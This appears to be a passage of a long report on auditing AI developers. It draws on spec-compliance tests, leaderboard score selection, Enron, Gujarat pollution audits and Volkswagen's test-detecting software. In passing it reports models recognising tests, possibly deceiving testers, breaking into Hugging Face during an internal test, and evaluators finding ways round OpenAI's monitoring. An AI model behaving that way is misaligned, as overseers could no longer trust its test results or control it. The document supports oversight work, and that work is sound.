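In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite left the most basic commitments unchanged but demoted one rule. Models must control and communicate the side effects of their actions, and users can now override this rule, which previously nobody outside OpenAI could do. OpenAI disclosed the change in its changelog, and the practical difference may be small. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI had removed "love humanity" and "be curious" as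 matters of style, when he considers them matters of substance.

Readers of a trial register make the same comparison, and it works for the same reason, that the old version stays available. But the archive doesn't link its versions to particular models. To call GPT-4o's behaviour a departure, a reader needs the version that was current when OpenAI trained it.

### What happened when researchers compared models with their specifications

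In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models follow the rules set by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in what they call the first systematic audit of this kind. An AI model wrote 20 test questions for each rule, sixteen models answered them, and AI models judged whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, a developer's own model both answered the questions and judged the answers, so no company could object that a rival's model had judged it unfairly.

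Anthropic's models satisfied their own rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The Google figure probably means the least, since its rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan doubts they still apply. The percentages also don't describe ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues picked questions that ranged from easy to hard.

Some failures were caused by flawed rules. OpenAI's specification at the time required models to disclaim expertise in emergencies and give only generic advice. Judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, though a bystander trying to save someone's life needs those instructions. A low score can mean that a model broke a good rule or sensibly ignored a bad one, so evaluators have to read the answers to tell which.

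In March 2026, OpenAI tested model answers for compliance with its Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test conversations covering every part of the spec that concerns text. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

| Model | Share of answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
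| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models tended to score higher, although the older ones were at a disadvantage because OpenAI tested them on rules it had partly written later. The model that did the grading scored highest. That may be a coincidence, since OpenAI's researchers checked its judgements against human ones, but using a different grader would be a simple safeguard. The questions were everyday ones without tricks, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

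It is still more than most companies publish about breaking their own rules. Because OpenAI released the test along with the scores, outsiders can question both. Chan wants developers to go further by reporting on every behaviour in the specification, before and after release, and by keeping a list of serious violations. He warns that a company that has to publish its compliance may write vaguer rules or leave out the difficult ones.

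### Choosing which score to publish

A specification declares how a model should behave. People mostly rely on published test scores to judge how well the model performs, and AI developers are about as free in choosing how to report them as SmithKline Beecham was in 2001.

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that developers often advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that a few companies could privately test many variants there before a release and withdraw the scores they disliked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

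Suppose that all 27 variants were equally good and that luck typically moved each score up or down by about 10 points. The best score would on average be about 20 points too high, and the company could publish it without falsifying anything, simply by leaving out the other 26. If the variants really did differ, picking the best one would be ordinary product development. The problem is publishing the score used to pick it, when a fresh test of the chosen model would remove most of the luck.

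The Llama 4 model that reached second place on the Arena in April 2025 was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When the Arena's operators tested the publicly downloadable version, it came in around 32nd. The operators still rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked. That reply addresses complaints from rival companies better than complaints from readers, who did not know how many variants a developer had tested to get its score.

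Singh and colleagues also found that having Arena data could more than double a model's relative performance on a test of similar questions. A high rank may therefore show that the developer prepared its model specifically for the Arena.

System cards have a related weakness. They are often long and detailed, but the developer decides which tests to include, usually after seeing the results. Chan points out that it can be unclear whether a behaviour in the specification has any test at all. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, discusses avoiding actions that destroy data, but it does not clearly include a test of whether the model pauses to ask for approval when it should. Tests also tend to miss very long conversations, in which a model's safeguards can weaken. Such gaps may only mean that nobody had time to build a test, but without a plan published in advance, readers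 can't tell whether the developer ran one and left it out because it went badly.

### What a register of AI evaluations would record

Medicine's experience suggests what an entry would need:

| Item | When to record it | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Before the test | Advertising a score from a model that users never get |
| The questions, settings, tools and number of attempts | Before the test | Choosing the conditions after seeing the scores |
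| The main measure, and the result that would delay a release | Before the test | Moving the threshold once the model has missed it |
| Who runs the test and who pays | Before the test | Concealing a conflict of interest |
| Changes to the plan, with dates and reasons | When they happen | Quietly switching outcomes |
| Every variant tested and every score, including abandoned runs | By a fixed deadline | Publishing the best of 27 |

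Anthropic already does something like this for its safety goals. The archive in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows a goal set on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 January 2027. The company aimed to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic declared the goal met on 6 October. Keeping the wording and date on record is good practice, but the test was whether Anthropic's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", and Anthropic itself judged whether they were.

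The main difficulty is that AI tests are easy to run in secret. A drug trial needs hospitals, an ethics board and hundreds of patients, so a company can hardly run one privately first and register it only if it goes well. An AI developer can run most tests in an afternoon and then declare a test it has already passed. The register would be much more convincing if independent testers withheld the questions until the developer had registered. For tests that the developer runs itself, the last row of the table would depend on the developer's word, unless an auditor could see its internal logs.

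Some plans are also too dangerous to publish, such as those containing questions about making a virus more infectious. A developer could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document that would change if anyone altered a word. Once the plan was safe to release, or a regulator asked for it, recomputing the hash would prove that it was the original. The register would have to count these sealed entries and require developers to open all of them eventually. Otherwise a developer could seal ten plans and reveal only the one that suited the result.

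A register could not cover every test, because developers test their models constantly during training. It would be enough to include the tests a company plans to advertise and those it uses to decide whether to release a model.

Journals made registration normal because researchers wanted to publish in them. Leaderboards have similar leverage and could refuse to list a model whose developer had not declared its variants. Large customers could ask for the same, and governments that buy AI systems are well placed to start. A law would reach companies that don't care about leaderboards or large customers, but it would achieve little without enforcement, as it did for clinical trials, where only 41% reported on time. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's group also runs a public website that names sponsors with overdue results. A similar site for AI would be cheap and wouldn't need the companies' permission.

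## What makes an independent audit honest: accounting, pollution control and car emissions

Even with a register of AI tests, readers would still rely on the developer for information about what happens inside the company. The usual remedy is an independent audit, in which outsiders see information that the public can't, check an institution's claims against it and report their conclusions. But auditors have approved false accounts and made up pollution readings, and regulators have certified cars designed to cheat emissions tests.

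### Who checks the auditor

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts every year. Andersen also sold Enron consulting services and earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, so it risked losing a lot of money if it upset Enron's managers. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing.

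Andersen and other accounting firms reviewed one another, usually every three years, under a scheme that the profession itself paid for. In January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, which its rival Deloitte had conducted.

Later that year Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Listed companies provide most of its funding, and the SEC supervises it. The board inspects accounting firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones every three years. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and the firm's quality controls. If they find a deficient audit and the firm can't rebut the finding, the board publishes it without naming the client, and the firm has to do the missing work. Criticisms of a firm's quality controls stay confidential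 if it fixes the problem within twelve months, which gives it an incentive to act quickly. All four of the biggest firms received such criticisms after the board's first, limited inspections in 2003.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) tested whether investors found company accounts more believable once these inspections began. When a company announces its annual profit, its share price reacts to the gap between the actual figure and analysts' forecasts. Investors should react less if they suspect that managers have manipulated the figure. The study therefore measured how far prices moved over three days for a gap of a given size, before and after the board first inspected each company's auditor. The comparison group was foreign companies that trade on American exchanges and whose foreign auditors the board was not yet inspecting.

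A 1% earnings surprise moved an American company's share price by 3.7% before the inspections and by about 4.4% afterwards. Other reforms introduced by the same Act at about the same time might also have reassured investors. But the board took three years to inspect all the smaller accounting firms, so Gipper and colleagues could also compare companies whose auditors had been inspected with companies whose auditors were still waiting. They also found a stronger reaction to surprises after inspection in this comparison. The increase was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to reassure investors by other means.

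The result is fairly convincing but not certain. Its strength depends partly on how the researchers treat extreme surprises, and it was weaker in some versions that allowed for permanent differences between companies. Gipper had been a research fellow at the board and Leuz an adviser to it, although the board did not fund the study. Share prices also show only what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate. Still, Gipper and colleagues cite other research in which inspections improved some audits, so the extra trust was probably at least partly warranted. That trust may also have helped companies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Credible Financial Statements Help Firms Raise Financing and Increase Investment* (2015), a study of the board's inspections abroad concluded that credible accounts help firms raise money and invest more.

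### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the 2002 Act, a listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, though a committee of its directors now makes the choice. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. With the help of the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, they created a market in which it did not.

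Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. A private firm visits each factory in this study three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the regulator. The rules look strict, since each audit team must have the right degrees, no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years running, and the regulator can strike off a firm that files false reports.

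However, the factory picks and pays the audit firm. Before the experiment, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The researchers chose about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010:

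- They drew an auditor for each factory at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not the places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

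The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise checks on a sample of those factories too, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution under both systems.

The readings for suspended particles, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, give the clearest picture of the old system. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the factories reported 93% of readings as within it, and 73% of all their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Repeat checks put only 19% of readings in that band and 59% above the limit. If factories had been spending just enough on filters to stay legal, the repeat checks would have found the same cluster just under the limit, so the auditors were apparently making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.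 They even reported ordinary figures for some very clean factories, presumably because inventing a reading cost less than taking one.

Under the new rules, the share of reported readings in that band fell to 39%. The share in the repeat checks was 14%, so some auditors were still misreporting. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the new rules cut such reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more truthfully at the factories under the new rules. This is good evidence that the rules made the difference, rather than better auditors.

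The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water, with no clear change in air pollution. Nearly all of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave mild offenders little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

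Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The repeat checks probably mattered too, since auditors who had recently had one became more accurate even at factories under the old system. Each change would probably have done less on its own. An assigned auditor who faced no repeat checks could take a bribe on top of the higher fee, and without random assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency to win the next customer.

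Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and that the lower pollution brought benefits of $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the checkers might start colluding with the auditors. About three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year under either system, and these may well include some of the dirtiest.

### Whether the product can recognise the test

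An honest auditor can still report a false result if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen admitted to arranging this when it pleaded guilty in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. In 2006, its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that the company could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. The engineers instead wrote software to cheat the emissions tests. When some of them objected that autumn, a supervisor told them to continue and, in substance, not to get caught.

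American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill for vehicles. Each test followed a published pattern of speeds so that results for different cars were comparable. When Volkswagen's software detected one of these patterns, it ran the emissions controls fully and the car passed. Otherwise it cut the controls back, and the car emitted up to 40 times the legal amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

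In 2012 some parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put extra strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that every car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also improved the detection by checking the angle of the steering wheel, since nobody needs to steer a car on a treadmill. Volkswagen installed this change in cars already on the road during routine maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used similar software in larger engines to save a fluid that cleans the exhaust, because using more of it would have required a bigger tank and a smaller boot.

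Regulators had few ways to notice Volkswagen's cheating. To get a certificate for a new model, a manufacturer sent in its own test results and a description of any device that altered the emissions controls. Volkswagen left the cheating software out of its description. Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because the software would have recognised that test too.

The people who exposed the cheating weren't looking for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, says it wanted to show European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real use. It commissioned West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on American roads with portable measuring equipment. Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) show that the university's team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000. West Virginia University's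 *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, of the two Volkswagens tested, one exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times.

These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Emissions are normally somewhat higher on the road than in the laboratory, and Dan Carder, who led the team, later said that road emissions three or four times the laboratory level would not surprise him, according to West Virginia University (2017). Volkswagen took advantage of this doubt for more than a year after the study came out in 2014. Its staff blamed driving patterns and technical faults and offered repairs that they knew would not solve the problem. California's regulator ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and then regulators threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. In August 2015 an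 employee went against his superiors' instructions and told Californian officials that the cars could detect whether they were on a treadmill or the road. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later. By then it had sold about 585,000 of the cars in the United States.

Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It also had to accept an outside monitor for three years, whom the Justice Department chose from candidates the company proposed. The plea agreement barred Volkswagen from hiring the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least two years afterwards, and from discussing doing so during the monitor's term. These terms remove some of the temptation that Gujarat's auditors faced, although the company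 still drew up the shortlist.

The monitor, former deputy attorney general Larry Thompson, certified Volkswagen's compliance programme in 2020. His certification covered the company's procedures, so it is only indirect evidence about its cars' emissions. For more direct evidence, the settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

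The testing rules changed as well. Within days of accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told all manufacturers that it was adding tests to find cheating software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. Officials declined to tell them what the tests would involve. The European Union began requiring road tests in 2017, though a working group had been preparing them before the scandal, according to ICCT (2014). In the same year, Carder noted that the United States still had no standard for measuring car emissions on the road.

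Volkswagen was probably not the only offender. ICCT later analysed tests of European diesel cars built before the 2017 rules and found suspicious emissions in at least 77% of tests and vehicle averages. ICCT chose the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and a high reading may result from poor engineering or a legal exemption. But a study summarised by ICCT (2017) found that diesel cars and vans certified in the laboratory emitted on average 2.3 times the legal limit in real use, so the laboratory test was a poor guide to real emissions even where nobody had proved fraud.

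### Conditions for an honest audit

The best-supported condition for an honest audit is that the audited party cannot choose the auditor, negotiate the fee or dismiss the auditor. The evidence is a randomised experiment in which the same audit firms reported differently depending on who hired them, though it covered only one kind of audit in one Indian state. For large companies, whose books take a long time to learn, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time. They also think that a few large auditors with reputations to protect may be more careful than many small ones, but Andersen, one of the largest in the world, is a counterexample.

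Somebody also has to redo part of the auditor's work without warning and be able to punish bad work. In Gujarat, engineering colleges redid some of the work, and the American accounting board does a version of both. Mutual review by competitors is a weak substitute, because the reviewer may be the one under review next time.

Tests should resemble ordinary use and vary enough that the product can't detect them. This also matters for AI models, which can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The evidence for such tests comes mainly from one scandal, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a product can't behave better in a test it doesn't detect. Results from varying tests are harder to compare, so regulators can keep a fixed test for comparing products and use an unpredictable one to catch cheating.

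Finally, the auditor should report directly to someone who will act on the result. Gujarat's moderate polluters carried on as before because the regulator rarely punished them, and Volkswagen kept making excuses until it risked losing permission to sell cars. The water company Severn Trent could withhold its auditors' full report from the regulator because it received the report first.

### How far to believe a pass

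Suppose that somebody living near one of the Gujarat factories learns that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. How likely is this to be true? The repeat checks supply the real share of readings within the limit, and the audit reports supply the claimed share. If auditors never report a legal reading as illegal, then

chance that a pass is genuine = share really within the limit ÷ share reported within the limit

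| | Factory hires the auditor | Random auditor, central fund, repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings really within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings reported within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that a pass is genuine | 66% | 92% |
| Chance that an illegal reading gets a pass | 65% | 14% |

Under the old system, in which factories hired their own auditors, about one pass in three was false, compared with one in twelve under the new system. A pass under the old system raised the chance that a reading was legal only from 56% to 66%. Under the new system, a pass raised it from 61.5% to 92%.

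These are best-case figures. If auditors sometimes marked a legal reading as illegal, for instance because pollution was higher on the day they came, more of the passes must have been false to produce the same totals. The figures also describe single readings, and a factory gets one for each of several pollutants, so the chance that all of its passes are genuine is lower.

A reader applying the last row of the table to another setting would need a new estimate of the share of readings that are legal. If only 20% were legal in some dirtier industry, 20 out of every 100 readings would pass correctly. Under the old system, 65% of the other 80, or 52, would also pass, so only 28% of passes would be genuine. Under the new system, about 11 illegal readings would pass, so 64% of passes would be genuine and more than a third would still be false.

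## Independent audits of AI developers

No AI developer's arrangement with outside evaluators meets all the conditions that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest. Under the new rules there, factories did not choose or pay their auditors, and a second team repeated part of the work. But evaluators have much better access to AI developers than they used to. In its early days METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, tested GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements that gave it no right to publish its findings. It later explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that those tests should not be called audits. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal tools.

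### What an audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders with deep access to a developer's non-public information check whether its safety and security claims are true and whether its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. The proposal covers companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best, mainly those that don't release their models' parameters.

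Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more can't replace independent audits, because developers have good reasons to keep many details secret. A company that explained exactly how it detects requests for help with a chemical weapon would help people evade detection. Much of what developers could publish means little to anyone without expertise. Brundage and colleagues expect the problem to grow. Developers may keep their most dangerous models for internal use, where outsiders can't test them, and may publish less so that criminals can't exploit the information. As models become more complicated, their answers will also reveal less about how they work, and some models may deceive testers.

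An auditor reads a developer's secret material and publishes a conclusion. The public still can't see the evidence, so it has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the auditor has less reason than the developer to mislead people, and enough access to notice when the developer is misleading them.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its training processes, computing use and decision records, and to interview staff. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an audit of released products alone would have missed the danger.

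Their proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor examining addiction could check OpenAI's promise not to train models to keep people chatting for no benefit to them. But claims about training on pirated books or excluded chats don't clearly fit any of the four categories, since information security mostly concerns theft. A developer might therefore pass such an audit while training on chats it had promised to leave out. Widening the audit to cover data claims should be fairly easy, because the auditor would already have access to the training process.

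Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a demand for audits. This is a reason to examine the costs closely, though not to reject the argument about secrecy. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, and that if only some companies take part, the careful ones will bear the expense while the careless ones avoid it.

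### The four assurance levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues rank them on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system | Much of what the company says | The best current practice, and their proposed minimum for all leading developers |
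| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks in greater depth | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with the most direct verification | Little enough to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A developer might secretly reward its model for prolonging conversations. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly test the model and read what the company handed over. The tests might show that the model tends to end with a question, but the company could leave the reward out of its documents. At AAL-2, the auditor would see more internal records and rely less on the company's summary of them, so the company would have to falsify records and probably involve more employees. At AAL-4, the auditor would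 verify the training directly enough that the company could not hide the reward.

When the public suspects a company of lying, it most needs an audit that can rule out deception, and nobody can do such an audit yet. Weaker audits still help, because each extra record and interview makes a lie harder to sustain. At Severn Trent, for instance, a six-month investigation uncovered what staff had hidden from visiting inspectors.

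Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They want each report to state the conditions its findings depend on, and they want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep inspections with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring in between.

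### The state laws of 2026

Three American states passed laws on AI audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition, the advocacy group that published *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, commented on the Illinois bill's wording and testified at hearings on the California bills, so it is not a neutral observer of those bills.

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and sets rules on access to the results, keeping them and publishing them |
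| California SB 813 | Tells the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will write standards and procedures for auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or conduct an AI audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Tells a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027 |

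Of these, only the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. It also requires them to publish a safety framework, update it each year and report on new models before release. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, the developer can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Chan raised the same worry about behaviour specifications.

An annual audit is also poorly suited to a company that releases several models a year. Financial auditors can work yearly because accounts cover a fixed period that has ended, but an AI developer may have replaced the audited model by the time the report appears.

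The states are also requiring or licensing audits before anyone has settled how to do them. The only generally recognised American framework for managing AI risks is voluntary, according to the Transparency Coalition. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could prove or disprove, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on a test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

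Cotra's objection applies most strongly to claims about future catastrophes. It applies much less to narrower claims, such as that a dataset excludes the chats of a user who opted out, because auditors can check these with existing methods. It may therefore make sense to start compulsory audits with narrower claims, though the Illinois law starts with catastrophic risk.

The Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to behave like accounting firms, whose reputations depend on their audits, and cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron. But the risk to its reputation didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies usually do in accounting, the auditors will face the same temptation. California's register might help if the state uses it to remove dishonest auditors, but Gujarat's regulator also had that power, and many auditors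 there still invented pollution readings.

Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the American accounting board, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. None of the new laws appears to provide for repeating an auditor's work.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have given outside evaluators access without waiting for a law to require it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he said he wanted them to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks.

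The first firm Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it depends on Anthropic as a supplier and Anthropic depends on it as a customer. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. Having the developer pay its evaluator directly is almost exactly the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

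The right to publish was harder to agree on. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

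Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

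Anthropic's reply omits its right to veto a METR review. On 20 October, staff at METR, which had worked with Anthropic before, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on part of the company's August report. The review discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and details of method after Anthropic's comments. So METR did decide what to publish, but only because Anthropic chose not to use its veto.

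The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October are better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they can't own shares in the company they evaluate. METR's staff get roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require METR to remove material in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model design. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a cut was justified. OpenAI had not announced a plan to bring in evaluators by 19 October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

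Three weeks later METR published its first findings under this kind of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out information that could help competitors. The cuts were much larger than "narrow categories" suggests, even if each one fitted one of them. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing.

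Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement, and the best reason to do so is that METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which an evaluator trying to please the company would probably have left out.

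Evaluators have also tested how developers monitor their own AI agents. For a review that METR published on 22 October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks looking for ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but that METR has not checked this. A week after the review, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the several layers of the company's current monitoring. METR carried out a similar three-week test at Anthropic in March. These reviews found faults that readers of a system card could not have found, and follow-up reviews would show whether the faults have been fixed.

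### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who pays the evaluator | Who chose the evaluator | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's new rules, for comparison | A central fund | Chance | Auditors reported to the regulator |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic at first, since it approves reports by new firms |
| METR's review of 20 October | METR's donors | Anthropic | Anthropic could veto it, but didn't |
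| METR inside Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |

METR has the most independent funding. It accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing a developer's goodwill would not threaten its finances. But a developer can withdraw access to its models, and METR can't do its most valuable work without that access.

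Gyges argues that METR is no real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR also discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. This criticism predates the October agreement, but the agreement left Anthropic to decide who evaluates its models. Anthropic had also declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

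Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority to impose consequences, but probably goes too far in concluding that METR is useless. METR can only publish, but that still matters to a company that wants customers, investors and governments to believe its safety claims. Publication would be a stronger threat if Anthropic committed to giving METR access for a fixed term, so that it couldn't end the access soon after a bad report.

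Barring evaluators from working at two developers at once would protect trade secrets, but it could weaken audits. An evaluator with a single host has more to lose by offending it. Evaluators would also lose the chance to compare companies, which Brundage and colleagues count among the main benefits of outside audits. A waiting period before an evaluator takes a job at a rival would address much of the risk to trade secrets.

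Two evaluators could also assess the same claim from the same evidence, without seeing each other's drafts. Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A large disagreement between two of them would show that at least one had made a mistake or held something back. This arrangement resembles the repeat checks in Gujarat, and it wouldn't require Anthropic to reveal anything more to the public.

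### Searching a model for a hidden aim

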